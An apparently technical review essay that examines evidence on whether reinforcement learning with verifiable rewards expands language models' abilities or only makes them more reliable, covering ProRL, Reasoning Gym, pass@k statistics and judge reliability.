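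The string-function experiment shows that this explanation is incomplete, however. Applying one function to the output of another is a clear case of joining modules, yet Yuan and colleagues' model failed at it after practising only single functions. A more useful distinction may be whether the model carries out the combined procedure itself. In BouncingSim, the model writes a program and a computer runs it. In the string task, the model has to apply both functions itself, in text, and keep track of the intermediate result. The training problems also differ, because even the simplest bouncing-ball program has to join motion, geometry and collisions. BouncingSim's "single" skills therefore already involve plenty of combination, while a problem with one string function involves none.

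The comparison with *OMEGA* also changes too many things at once. The models came from different generations, and BouncingSim had six times as many training problems. Sun and colleagues offer the distinction between merging and inventing as an interpretation of the two results, and they give no rule for deciding in advance which one a new task requires. One could test this explanation on a single set of skills. It would have much better support if a model that learned to write programs for *OMEGA*'s separate skills could also write programs for their combinations, while a model that worked by hand could not solve the combinations.

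*RLVE* (2025), a suite of 400 generated training environments, deliberately has models work through tasks, such as sorting a list, that a program could do for them. The hope is that habits such as breaking a problem down and checking the result will carry over to other tasks. If the distinction above is right, this training should produce weaker transfer to combined tasks than BouncingSim did, unless the training set includes combinations.

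### Reasoning Gym

DELTA studies one or a few task families at a time. The other main evidence that generated puzzles can expand what a model solves comes from training on nearly a hundred task families at once, using the Reasoning Gym library. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which has more than 100 puzzle generators covering areas including algebra, algorithms, logic, graphs, geometry and games.

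They also ran small training experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the first set, they trained the model on several tasks from one category and tested it on another task from the same category, using 50 test problems and three runs.

| Category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0% | 16.7% |
| Algorithmic | 52.3% | 59.7% |
| Arithmetic | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| Cognition | 40.3% | 42.3% |
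| Games | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that the result for games shows that training created an entirely new reasoning ability, but the evidence is weak. A score of 3.3% is fewer than two of the 50 problems, and without pass@k curves we can't tell whether the starting model would have solved as many with a few more attempts.

In a second set of experiments, Stojanovski and colleagues tested the models on categories absent from their training. Training on algorithmic tasks raised accuracy in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2% and in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9%. These gains are larger than most of those from training and testing on the same category. A model is unlikely to learn geometry from algorithmic puzzles, so at least part of the improvement must come from something more general. It might be a habit of working step by step, or of putting the answer in the place the verifier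 checks. The reward included 0.2 for correct formatting on top of 1.0 for a correct answer, and the researchers attribute part of the rapid early rise in reward to the model learning the format.

### Three weeks of training

Nvidia's ProRL, short for "prolonged reinforcement learning", tested whether much longer training would let a model go beyond its starting point. The earlier comparison of problems gained and lost included two versions of the model. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, describe how Nvidia trained it. The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The training set mixed five kinds of problem:

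| Kind of problem | Number | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | pass/fail |
| Programming | 24,000 | share of test cases passed |
| Science | 25,000 | pass/fail |
| Reasoning Gym puzzles (96 tasks) | 37,000 | partial credit |
| Following instructions | 10,000 | partial credit |

Training consisted of eight consecutive runs and took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks on the 32 GPUs that Nvidia used. The researchers watched the model's scores on a validation set and adjusted the training when something went wrong. When answers grew long and repetitive, for example, they began to penalise answers that failed to stop. Later they raised the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32, and for the last run they doubled the length limit to about 16,000 tokens.

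The most distinctive feature was resetting the reference model, the frozen copy of the starting model used for the KL penalty. Liu, Diao and colleagues found that the penalty could dominate training as the model moved away from the copy, so they occasionally replaced the copy with a recent version of the model being trained and cleared the optimiser's running record of past updates. In one case, programming scores fell sharply when the first run continued without a reset, and a reset let them recover.

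In principle, resets loosen the limit that the starting model imposes. In the idealised training that Wu and colleagues analyse, each round multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. If that factor is 100, one round raises a one-in-a-million chance of success to only 1 in 10,000. Two resets allow three rounds, which raise the chance to 50%. But ProRL's penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, and in the same analysis a penalty that light would hardly restrain the model even without resets. The resets probably helped mainly by keeping a very long run stable.

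### Which puzzles became solvable

ProRL's largest gain was on the puzzles, where its average score rose by 54.8 percentage points, compared with 14.7 in mathematics and 13.9 in programming. Answer format accounts for some of this gain. The puzzle prompts required the answer to be between special tags, but the starting model consistently used the box notation common in mathematics, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. The trained model quickly reached high accuracy on these easier tasks.

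Liu, Diao and colleagues report much weaker progress on puzzles about grids, code, cognition and games, where the model often failed to improve meaningfully. They suggest that it lacked either the core skills or the background knowledge, and might need worked examples before reinforcement learning could help. On that view, long training extends abilities the model already partly has rather than creating missing ones.

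These scores are averages over single attempts, so they can't separate sharpening from capability expansion. Wu and colleagues' retest, whose authors include several of ProRL's, does so for 15 puzzles. It concentrated on tasks that the ProRL team had singled out as difficult for the starting model, which should have favoured the case for expansion. The puzzles fall into three groups:

| Result with many attempts | Number of puzzles | Example |
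|---|---|---|
| Starting model catches up | 9 | hard graph colouring |
| ProRL stays ahead | 3 | Boxnet |
| Starting model overtakes | 3 | leg counting |

On the hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the problems with one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both solved 100% with 2,048 attempts. On leg counting, which asks for the total number of legs in a list of animals, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%. Training made ProRL more reliable on both tasks, but apparently left it unable to solve some leg-counting problems that the starting model could solve.

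Besides Boxnet, ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model on a second graph-colouring task, with 20 vertices, and on arc_1d, where the model must infer a rule that transforms a row of symbols. These three puzzles are the best candidates for expansion in ProRL, because its lead lasted up to the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried. The lead shows that ProRL solved more of the problems, but it may have done so without a different method. Comparing ProRL's successful answers with the starting model's attempts would show whether the methods differ.

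The arc_1d result shows that average scores can also understate progress, because a model can learn to solve more problems in a task while remaining unreliable on it. Grid puzzles were among the categories where Liu, Diao and colleagues saw little progress, but ProRL solved arc_1d problems that its starting model missed at every budget tested.

### Are the gains largest where the model starts weakest?

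*OMEGA* cites the original ProRL paper for the claim that reinforcement learning helps most on tasks where the starting model does badly. If true, this would support the view that a task's difficulty for the starting model makes expansion possible. But some of this relationship would appear whatever training does, because a model that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, while one that starts at 10% can gain up to 90. If training brought every task to the same final score, the tasks with the lowest starting scores would show the largest gains.

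Formatting errors strengthen the pattern, because training will produce a very large gain on any task that the starting model fails only because of its answer format. A fairer test would first correct the starting model's format and then compare gains in pass@k at a large k.

Other experiments don't show a consistent relationship between starting accuracy and improvement. In *OMEGA*, accuracy on logic-grid puzzles began at 30% and rose by 61 points on problems like those in training, while accuracy on geometry began below 15% and rose by 31. The gap was wider on harder versions, where logic grids gained 53 points and geometry 8. Accuracy at finding the greatest common divisor of large integers stayed at 3% at the highest difficulty, even after the researchers added harder problems to the training set. In Stojanovski and colleagues' experiments, the category that started at zero gained less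 than the one that started at 90%. A low starting score leaves more room for improvement, but it can also mean that the model has too little skill to build on.

### What a mixed training set hides

ProRL's design makes it hard to say what caused even its genuine gains. The Boxnet improvement might have come from practice on Boxnet, other planning puzzles or programming problems, from longer training, or from the partial credit for puzzles. DELTA's HAS experiment avoids most of this uncertainty by training on one family and showing that the pass/fail reward alone is not enough.

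*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on other subjects could improve a model's mathematics, and concluded that gains in mathematics mostly draw on what the starting model already had. On AIME problems, the curve for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on several subjects crossed its starting model's curve, as in Yue and colleagues' study, but the trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its starting model throughout. ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model may therefore be a poor guide to what the same training would do for a larger model.

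A correct answer to a puzzle also reveals little about how the model reached it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a more recent study of Reasoning Gym, tested on 40 tasks whether the steps a model writes can be checked independently and whether they affect its answer. On a geometry task, training tended to produce concrete calculations that met both conditions, but rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure this in general. The study left out tasks that the starting model never solved, so it can't show how models reason on problems that training made solvable. DELTA has an advantage here too, because its answers are programs and anyone can read the method directly from the code that passes the tests, whatever the model wrote before it.

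ProRL's starting model had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, which makes it even harder to tell whether reinforcement learning produced new methods. The DeepSeek-R1 text used for distillation may have contained methods that the small model could imitate only in fragments, and reinforcement learning might then have assembled those fragments into a working method. The trained model would then solve a puzzle that the starting model could not, but with a method that came from DeepSeek-R1. Repeating ProRL's training from a model of the same size without the distillation would show how much of the gain depends on it.

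## What many failed attempts show about the starting model

The strongest claims of capability expansion involve tasks that the starting model never solved in many attempts. For example, before training, the model failed all 128 attempts at every HAS puzzle. This result puts an upper limit on the model's plausible success rate, but it doesn't show why the model failed. The model may lack a necessary skill, or it may be able to do every step but rarely get them all right in one answer.

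### How much a zero rules out

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of n failures is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

This is the usual 95% upper bound on the success rate after n failures and no successes.

| Failed attempts | Highest plausible success rate |
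|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 12,800 | 0.023% |

A success rate of 2.3% is poor for a user but more than enough for training, because about 17% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a success, and GRPO could learn from each of those groups. Even at 0.29%, about one group in 43 would contain a success.

The last row of the table applies to the HAS family, where the starting model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems. Pooling these attempts gives an upper limit of 0.023% on the model's average success rate, a hundred times lower than the limit from a single problem. This limit holds even if some problems are harder than others, but it applies only to the average. The model could have a 2.3% chance on one puzzle and none on the other 99. Applying the lower limit to every problem requires assuming that they are about equally hard for the model,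 which is reasonable for puzzles from one generator at one difficulty setting but not for 30 competition problems.

Even at a success rate of 0.023%, ordinary reinforcement would have some correct programs to reward. Sun and colleagues sampled 768 programs per training step, so a correct one would appear about every five or six steps. Their failed run with the pass/fail reward could lower this upper limit on the starting model's success rate without any new sampling. While every rollout fails, the model hardly changes, so each step adds 768 attempts by what is practically the starting model.

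### When every step is possible but the whole is not

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang et al.) argues that long runs of failures often come from steps the model performs unreliably. If success at each step is independent of the others, the model's chance of solving the whole problem is the product of its chances of getting each step right.

A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 40% of the time solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts (0.4¹⁰), so its pass@128 is only about 1.3%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the problem in about 35% of single attempts. As in the earlier example with 20 steps, the problem now counts as newly solved, though the model has learned no new step. Pooling 100 such problems, with 128 attempts at each, would still leave a 26% chance that the untrained model solves none of them.

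Wang and colleagues conclude that training can amplify single steps and also create a new ability to solve whole problems. They define capability by results, so a model that fails a problem despite exhaustive sampling lacks the capability, even if it can do parts of the problem. Much of their disagreement with Yue and colleagues is therefore about what to call the same process.

However, their threshold for "exhaustive" is low. They treat a problem as practically impossible for the model after 128 failures, which allows a success rate of up to 2.3%. In their example, a model has a 30% chance of completing each of five steps, so it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. They expect no success in 128 attempts, but the model would succeed at least once about 27% of the time.

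To test the argument, the researchers invented four small systems of symbols with fixed rules for combining two elements. In one, an element is a set of three letters, and combining two elements adds the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and wrapping round after Z. For example, A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. The other systems use coded steps along a number line, knitting instructions that cancel, and sequences of Rubik's Cube moves. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 problems that each required one operation, then tested them on 800 problems that required two to five.

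Wang and colleagues counted a problem as solvable if a model succeeded in at least 16 of 128 attempts. Of the test problems that a starting model failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable, with an average success rate of about 60%. Luck can't explain this change, since a problem with a starting success rate at the 2.3% limit would average only three successes in 128 attempts. The researchers also measured accuracy on each step separately, and the product of these accuracies correlated with accuracy on the whole problem at 0.69 to 0.96.

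The correlation supports the argument but doesn't establish it. Longer chains lower both success on the whole and the product, so the two would correlate even if the first were always half the second. Comparing the two values directly would be a stricter test. Training used only single operations, yet the reward began near zero, so some models may have learned the operations or the required answer format during training instead of becoming more reliable at steps they already knew.

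The argument does help explain why, after training, a model can fail at some problems it could solve before. Llama and Gemma got worse at some operations they had handled well, even though their average improved. Losses on each step compound as gains do. If accuracy on each step drops from 90% to 70%, success on a ten-step problem falls from 35% to under 3%.

### What compounding leaves unexplained

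The string-function experiment is one exception, because practice on single functions didn't carry over to longer chains. The structure of the tasks may matter. A chain in Wang and colleagues' systems resembles a sum, which a model can work through by combining two elements at a time, whereas it has to evaluate a nested function call from the innermost function outward.

There are further exceptions in ordinary mathematics. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model break 354 problems into intermediate results, or milestones. They tested six models on each milestone alone, then on the full problem with no help, with the list of milestones, and with both the milestones and their answers. Each model solved every milestone but never the full problem, even when given the milestones' answers, for between 33% and 48% of the problems. The range was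 24% to 37% after they removed apparent grading errors.

The model was given the milestone answers, so errors compounding across the milestones can't explain these failures. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts, yet failed the full problem eight times after receiving both answers. But the test doesn't show the model the last step, which joins the milestones into the final answer, because that would give the answer away. Some of the failures may therefore come from a hard last step, not from an inability to combine results. The problems were also chosen to be difficult, so the percentages don't describe mathematics in general.

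Compounding also can't help with a step the model never takes. Suppose nine steps each succeed 90% of the time and the tenth has a one-in-a-million chance. The full solution succeeds about four times in ten million, and perfecting the other nine steps would only raise that to ten in ten million. Absorption in the Boolean circuits may have been such a step, since the model never used it even after training. The number of failures looks much the same whether ten steps are unreliable or one is missing, so researchers have to examine the steps within the solutions to tell which is the case.

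### Which decisions carry the gain

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, did this by letting two models write one solution together. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its first-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they combined the two versions in a procedure called RL-replace:

1. Both models read the solution so far, and each ranks the possible next tokens.
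2. If their top choices differ, the procedure writes the trained model's choice.
3. If their top choices agree, the starting model samples the next token as usual.

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Although the paper's subtitle calls these tokens "a few decisions", there are roughly 250 of them per solution, and each affects everything written after it. The combined solutions were nearly twice as long as the starting model's.

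The gain from training depended on choosing particular words at particular points. The trained model always opened with "Alright", and forcing the starting model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model's later word choices added another 5.2 percentage points, and no simple rule reproduced them. Inserting "Wait" at fixed places lowered accuracy to 4.5%, although the trained model uses the word often. When Zhang and colleagues kept the "Alright" opening but used the starting model's own top choice wherever the two models disagreed, the score was 14.7%.

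A problem from AIME 2025 illustrates how a single choice can matter. It asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers x and y from −100 to 100 that satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. Both families contain (0, 0), so the answer is 117 rather than 118. The starting model could factor the equation, but it failed all 16 attempts and never checked for an overlap. In one combined solution, it reached 118 and was about to start a new section, but the trained model's choice, "Wait", replaced the heading. The starting model then wrote most of the check itself and got 117, which shows an ability, when prompted, that was not visible in its 16 failed attempts.

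The same experiments weaken one argument for sharpening. Karan and Du's resampling method, which they had reported matched RLVR without training, recovered only 18% to 27% of RLVR's gain on MATH500 across three pairs of models. On AIME it gave no consistent improvement, at least with Zhang and colleagues' settings and 8,192-token limit. Favouring outputs that were already likely under the starting model was therefore not enough on the harder problems.

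With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the starting model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the starting model just misses significance. The trained model's choices can evidently be useful even when its own pass@k curve shows no expansion. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created solutions the starting model couldn't produce, because the combination is a third system and 256 attempts can't show everything a model could write.

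### Choosing problems by their results

Zhang and colleagues also found eight problems that the combination solved at least once in 16 attempts while both models failed every time. Its success rate on these problems was 9.4%, but it fell to 3.6% with 256 attempts per problem. They had picked the problems because the combination solved them, so luck inflated the first figure. They therefore don't count these problems as evidence that the combination can solve problems the trained model cannot. A model with a 3.6% success rate would fail 16 attempts in a row more than half the time.

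Choosing problems because the starting model failed them creates the opposite error. If a model gets 128 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, it will fail to solve about 276 of them by chance. If training changes nothing and the "trained" model gets another 128 attempts at each of those 276, it will solve about 200, which looks like a large expansion in what the model can solve.

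*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* shows that a model can solve many previously unsolved problems on a retest. Qwen3-8B-Base had failed all 354 of the paper's problems in eight attempts at each, with a limit of 4,000 tokens. When the researchers sampled the same model again with a limit of 16,000, it solved 76 of them. The longer limit and the new attempts both contributed, but the figures don't show how much each did.

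### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A starting model may be able to solve problems it has failed, but lucky right answers can also make it look more capable than it is. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such lucky answers explain why starting models catch up at large k. Their measure, CoT-Pass@k, is calculated like pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if the answer and the chain of thought, the reasoning written before the answer, are both correct. If 4 of 16 answers are right but only one has sound reasoning, pass@4 is 73% and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

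There were too many solutions to read by hand, so the researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to judge each one several times. They checked some of its verdicts on hard problems themselves. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its trained version. The starting model caught up on pass@k, as usual, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@k for AIME 2024 and 2025 through 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

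Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average, provided that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. For example, if 30% of a model's solutions use correct reasoning, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time while the rest reach it 20% of the time, the average advantage is about +1.0 for solutions with correct reasoning and −0.4 for the others. This explains how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning, but it is compatible with sharpening, because the model must already sample the correct reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can fail, in which case training reinforces flawed reasoning.

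These results all depend on the judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested it in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* by damaging 720 correct solutions in controlled ways. They gave the original judge and two larger models Wen and colleagues' instructions, with two added lines about language. The table shows the share of solutions each judge accepted.

| Solution | Original judge | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 |
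|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| One number in the middle changed | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| Only the final answer changed | 71% | 18% | 34% |
| Answer changed everywhere it appears | 62% | 25% | 54% |

None of the judges detected the altered number in the reasoning. The two larger judges responded mainly to mismatches between the reasoning and the answer, and they accepted wrong answers more often when the same wrong answer appeared throughout the solution. The original judge also accepted most wrong answers.

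The gap that Wen and colleagues reported may still be real despite the audit. A changed digit may be a smaller flaw than the ones in a starting model's reasoning, and judges did reject many correct answers from Qwen2.5 models, the family that Wen and colleagues studied. For those models, pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by 19.7 points on average. The difference was only 4.1 points for newer models, so CoT-Pass@64 now adds little to pass@64. But the gap is no longer good evidence about reasoning, because the judge may have responded to another difference between the starting and trained models, such as how completely they write out their solutions.

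Programs can check reasoning more reliably where the task allows it. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example of a solution that omits a rule its conclusion needs. A formal checker rejected the step, while language-model judges accepted it, apparently supplying the missing rule themselves. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' rewriting task, a program can make this kind of exact check on every line.

### What a convincing test needs

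A test that a skill was absent before training would need several controls:

1. The experimenters choose the test problems before seeing either model's results. If they do select problems that the starting model failed, they sample both models afresh and use only the new attempts.
2. They report the upper limit on the starting model's success rate and compare it with the number of rollouts in training. Sun and colleagues' flat stretch of 450 steps contained about 350,000 programs. To show that the starting model would probably have produced fewer than one correct program in that many, they would need about a million failures from it.
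3. Both models get a prompt and an answer format that they can follow, the same sampling settings, and enough tokens to finish. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised the limit from about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, the pass@64 of Qwen3.5 models on AIME 2026 rose from 40.0% to 96.7% without any training.
4. They test each step separately, including the one that joins the others. A useful method is to give the starting model a correct partial solution and sample only what comes next. Ten steps at 40% each would then show up within a few dozen attempts per step. A step that never appears in 1,024 attempts, after several different correct beginnings, is a much better candidate for something the model lacked.
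5. A program checks the reasoning, or the experimenters publish how their judge responds to planted errors. They also test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, because a model can write a valid derivation that it doesn't use. On Reasoning Gym, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* found that training strengthened this dependence only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

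## Is the cause the novelty of the task or its difficulty?

The clearest cases of capability expansion come from tasks that were both unfamiliar to the starting model and nearly impossible for it. Either property could explain the gains. To separate their effects, we need results from unfamiliar puzzles that the model can often solve and from familiar kinds of problems that it never solves.

The table sorts some of the earlier experiments by both properties.

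| | Often solved at the start | Rarely or never solved at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar task | Standard mathematics benchmarks: Yue and colleagues' trained models became more reliable but usually solved no more problems with many attempts | Olympiad problems: Yue and colleagues' starting model failed about a third of them 256 times each, and training brought no net gain |
| Unfamiliar task | One- and two-function string problems: training only made the model more reliable. Family-relationship puzzles: with many attempts, ProRL solved fewer than its starting model | HAS puzzles in Manufactoria: the trained model solved all of them. Five-function string problems: training added about 25 points at 1,024 attempts |

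The left-hand column contains no expansion, which is largely true by definition, but it does show that an unfamiliar task isn't enough.

The right-hand column is more informative, because only the difficulty explanation predicts expansion on familiar problems that the model always fails. The olympiad result seems to favour the novelty explanation, but it is a net figure, so losses on some problems could have offset gains on others. Studies that follow individual problems have more mixed results.

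### Mathematics problems that the model failed 256 times

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set of about 7,500 problems. They made 20 passes, or epochs, through the set, with eight rollouts per problem in each pass. At several points, they sampled 256 answers to each of 976 other problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. Before training, the model solved 711 of these problems at least once and never solved the other 265.

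| Of the 265 initially unsolved problems | After 2 epochs | After 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer in 256 | 70 | 38 |
| At least two | 27 | 17 |
| At least five | 3 | 3 |

After 20 epochs, the model also failed 152 of the 711 problems it had solved before training, so it lost four problems for each one it gained.

Many of the gains could be due to luck. After two epochs, 43 of the 70 newly solved problems had only one correct answer. If training had changed nothing, a single correct answer would have been equally likely to appear among the 256 answers sampled before training or the 256 sampled after. Five correct answers are stronger evidence of a gain, since all five would fall in the later set only 3% of the time. But among 100 problems with five correct answers across the two sets, about three would still show this pattern by chance. The losses are better supported,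 because 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five correct answers before training.

Chen and colleagues also found that 68 of the 265 problems had a correct answer at two or more consecutive checkpoints. The trained model therefore probably had a real chance of solving them, but the starting model may have had one too. A second set of samples from the starting model would show how many of the 70 gains need another explanation.

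Some problems also count as unsolved because of how the model presents its answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted an answer in any box in the response, the starting model's scores rose on every benchmark. They attribute the gains from short training partly to better instruction following. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model from the same family. On problems this model rarely solved, the gain from training was somewhat larger when more of its original samples lacked a final boxed answer (correlation 0.26).

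A model can also fail because it runs out of tokens. *POPE* (2026) reports that such problems are often easy to train on, because the model only has to shorten its reasoning. It therefore classes a problem as hard only if the model still fails when allowed 32,000 tokens per answer.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) provides the most direct evidence against new abilities in this cell. It compared successful answers from trained models with failed answers from their starting models. A human reader confirmed ten steps as new in a random sample of the trained models' answers, but nine of them appeared elsewhere in the starting models' samples. This suggests that training mostly helped the models finish and made them more reliable, and rarely extended what they could solve.

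### Why training loses solvable problems

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to "overtraining" on problems that the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or effectively 100%. Raising the success rate further can't improve pass@256, but each update still makes the model more likely to produce the solutions it already samples most. Over many updates, the model may stop producing the unusual solutions that other problems require.

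The timing of the losses fits this account. The share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16% to 64% during the run. Between epochs 5 and 20, average first-attempt accuracy on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The researchers then trained separate models only on groups with zero, one, four or eight successes out of eight. The model trained on groups with no successes scored higher than the starting model at pass@256 on two difficult benchmarks. Training on groups with higher success rates tended to produce larger declines.

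This supports the idea that hard problems are better training material for expansion. However, Chen and colleagues go further and argue that only groups with no successes can meaningfully raise pass@256. They take one success in eight attempts to mean a success rate of about 12.5%, but it may be a lucky hit on a much harder problem. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, pass@256 is only 23%, and reinforcing the lucky answer could raise it considerably. Such rare successes probably caused the jump on the HAS puzzles.

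### How a group of failures can produce an update

GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group fails, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Chen and colleagues instead give each failure a reward of −1 and each success a positive reward, without subtracting the average. Each failure then makes that wrong answer less likely, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, other answers become more likely.

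Suppose a simplified model chooses among three answers. It gives wrong answer A 90% of the time, wrong answer B 9% of the time and the right answer, C, 1% of the time. Each answer has an internal score that determines its probability. For a single small update that only penalises failures, the average push on each score is

push = the answer's probability − its share of the sampled answers

In groups with no successes, A makes up about 90.9% of the samples on average and B about 9.1%. The resulting pushes are:

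| Answer | Probability | Average share of samples | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.900 | 0.909 | −0.009 |
| B (wrong) | 0.090 | 0.091 | −0.001 |
| C (right) | 0.010 | 0 | +0.010 |

Penalising wrong answers makes the right answer more likely even if the model never sampled it. But the push is only as large as the answer's current probability, so an answer with a one-in-a-million chance would get a push of one in a million. If every possible answer were wrong, the pushes would cancel on average. Penalising failures can therefore help the model with problems it occasionally solves, but it gives almost no guidance on problems far beyond its ability.

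The model can occasionally solve many of the problems for which a whole group of attempts fails. Chen and colleagues calculate that a problem with a pass@256 of 90% still produces eight failures in a row 93% of the time. Much of the training in the zero-success run may therefore have been on problems that the starting model could already solve with 256 attempts.

Another weakness of the comparison between success levels is that the kind of update changes with the difficulty. Groups with no successes contain only penalties, and groups with eight successes contain only rewards. Zhu and colleagues had already found that training on failures alone roughly preserved pass@256, while training on successes alone reduced it. To isolate difficulty, one could penalise only the failures in groups with four successes and see whether pass@256 still falls.

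A training method based on the overtraining account also did more to prevent losses than to produce gains. It puts about two-thirds of the training weight on groups with no successes and ignores groups with four or more. Pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025 (three more problems out of 30), stayed at 78.5% on OlympiadBench, and rose by only 0.2 points on Minerva.

### Programming problems

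In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tracked how well IBM's Granite-3.3-8B solved hard programming problems during training. Before reinforcement learning, they gave the model an extra stage of training on text about mathematics, programming and science, so the tasks were familiar by design. They assembled 19,000 programming problems, about 12,000 of which went unsolved in 16 attempts. The model's success rate on these unsolved problems rose steadily during training.

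This shows that a model can later solve a familiar problem it failed at first, but 16 attempts are too few to establish much more. Runwal and colleagues also measured progress on the training problems, so the result doesn't show whether the model could solve new problems of the same difficulty.

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for expansion on familiar problems. The model's task is to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do, in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A specification for a sorting program would require the output to be in order and contain the same items as the input, without describing how to sort them. To be accepted, a specification must compile, classify test cases correctly and pass review by several language-model judges.

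Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on about 19,500 examples and then trained it by reinforcement learning on other problems. The test used 300 LeetCode programming problems that appeared in neither stage. With 256 attempts per problem, the results were:

| Result within 256 attempts | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both models solved it | 256 |
| Only the trained model solved it | 33 |
| Only the starting model solved it | 1 |
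| Neither model solved it | 10 |

The trained model solved 77% of the problems that its starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. It gained 33 problems and lost one, a difference that luck can't explain. It also solved more problems with eight attempts per problem (88.2%) than the starting model did with 256 (85.7%).

More attempts might shrink the gap. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, the trained model succeeded on 20 prompts that the starting model failed when each model had 128 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model succeeded on ten of them. The fine-tuned model may likewise have a small chance of satisfying some of the 33 specifications.

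The task's familiarity is also debatable. LeetCode problems are common in training data, but this way of writing specifications is not. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.8-27B produced an acceptable specification for only 14.3% of the problems in four attempts. Fine-tuning raised this to 40.7%, so the format was already familiar when reinforcement learning began.

However, fine-tuning damaged other abilities. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 84.1% to 31.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 69.3%. Reinforcement learning therefore started from a model that was worse at mathematics than the original, so some of the 33 gains may reflect the recovery of lost abilities.

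A smaller concern is that the reward also relied on language-model judges, so the model could have learned to write specifications that they wrongly accept. But expert reviewers checked 100 accepted specifications and confirmed 90. First-attempt accuracy also rose from 57.3% to 91.9% on Verina, a separate benchmark that tests specifications against human-curated references.

The results differ sharply from those in mathematics. In both experiments the starting model had failed each problem 256 times, but training made 77% of the problems solvable in one and 14% in the other. Some of the 14% may be luck. The two experiments differ in model, task and reward. Wang and colleagues gave partial credit for passing early checks, so the model could still learn which attempts were better from a group with no fully correct specification. A task's difficulty for the starting model therefore leaves room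 for training to expand what the model can solve, but doesn't determine the size of the expansion.

### Gains on hard problems and forgetting on easy ones

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that training on hard problems expands what a model can solve but also makes it forget easier problems. They use this to explain why studies of familiar and unfamiliar tasks disagree. A model has a lot to forget on familiar tasks, so the losses can hide the gains, which are easier to see on unfamiliar tasks because there is little to forget. "Primacy bias" is their term for a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first.

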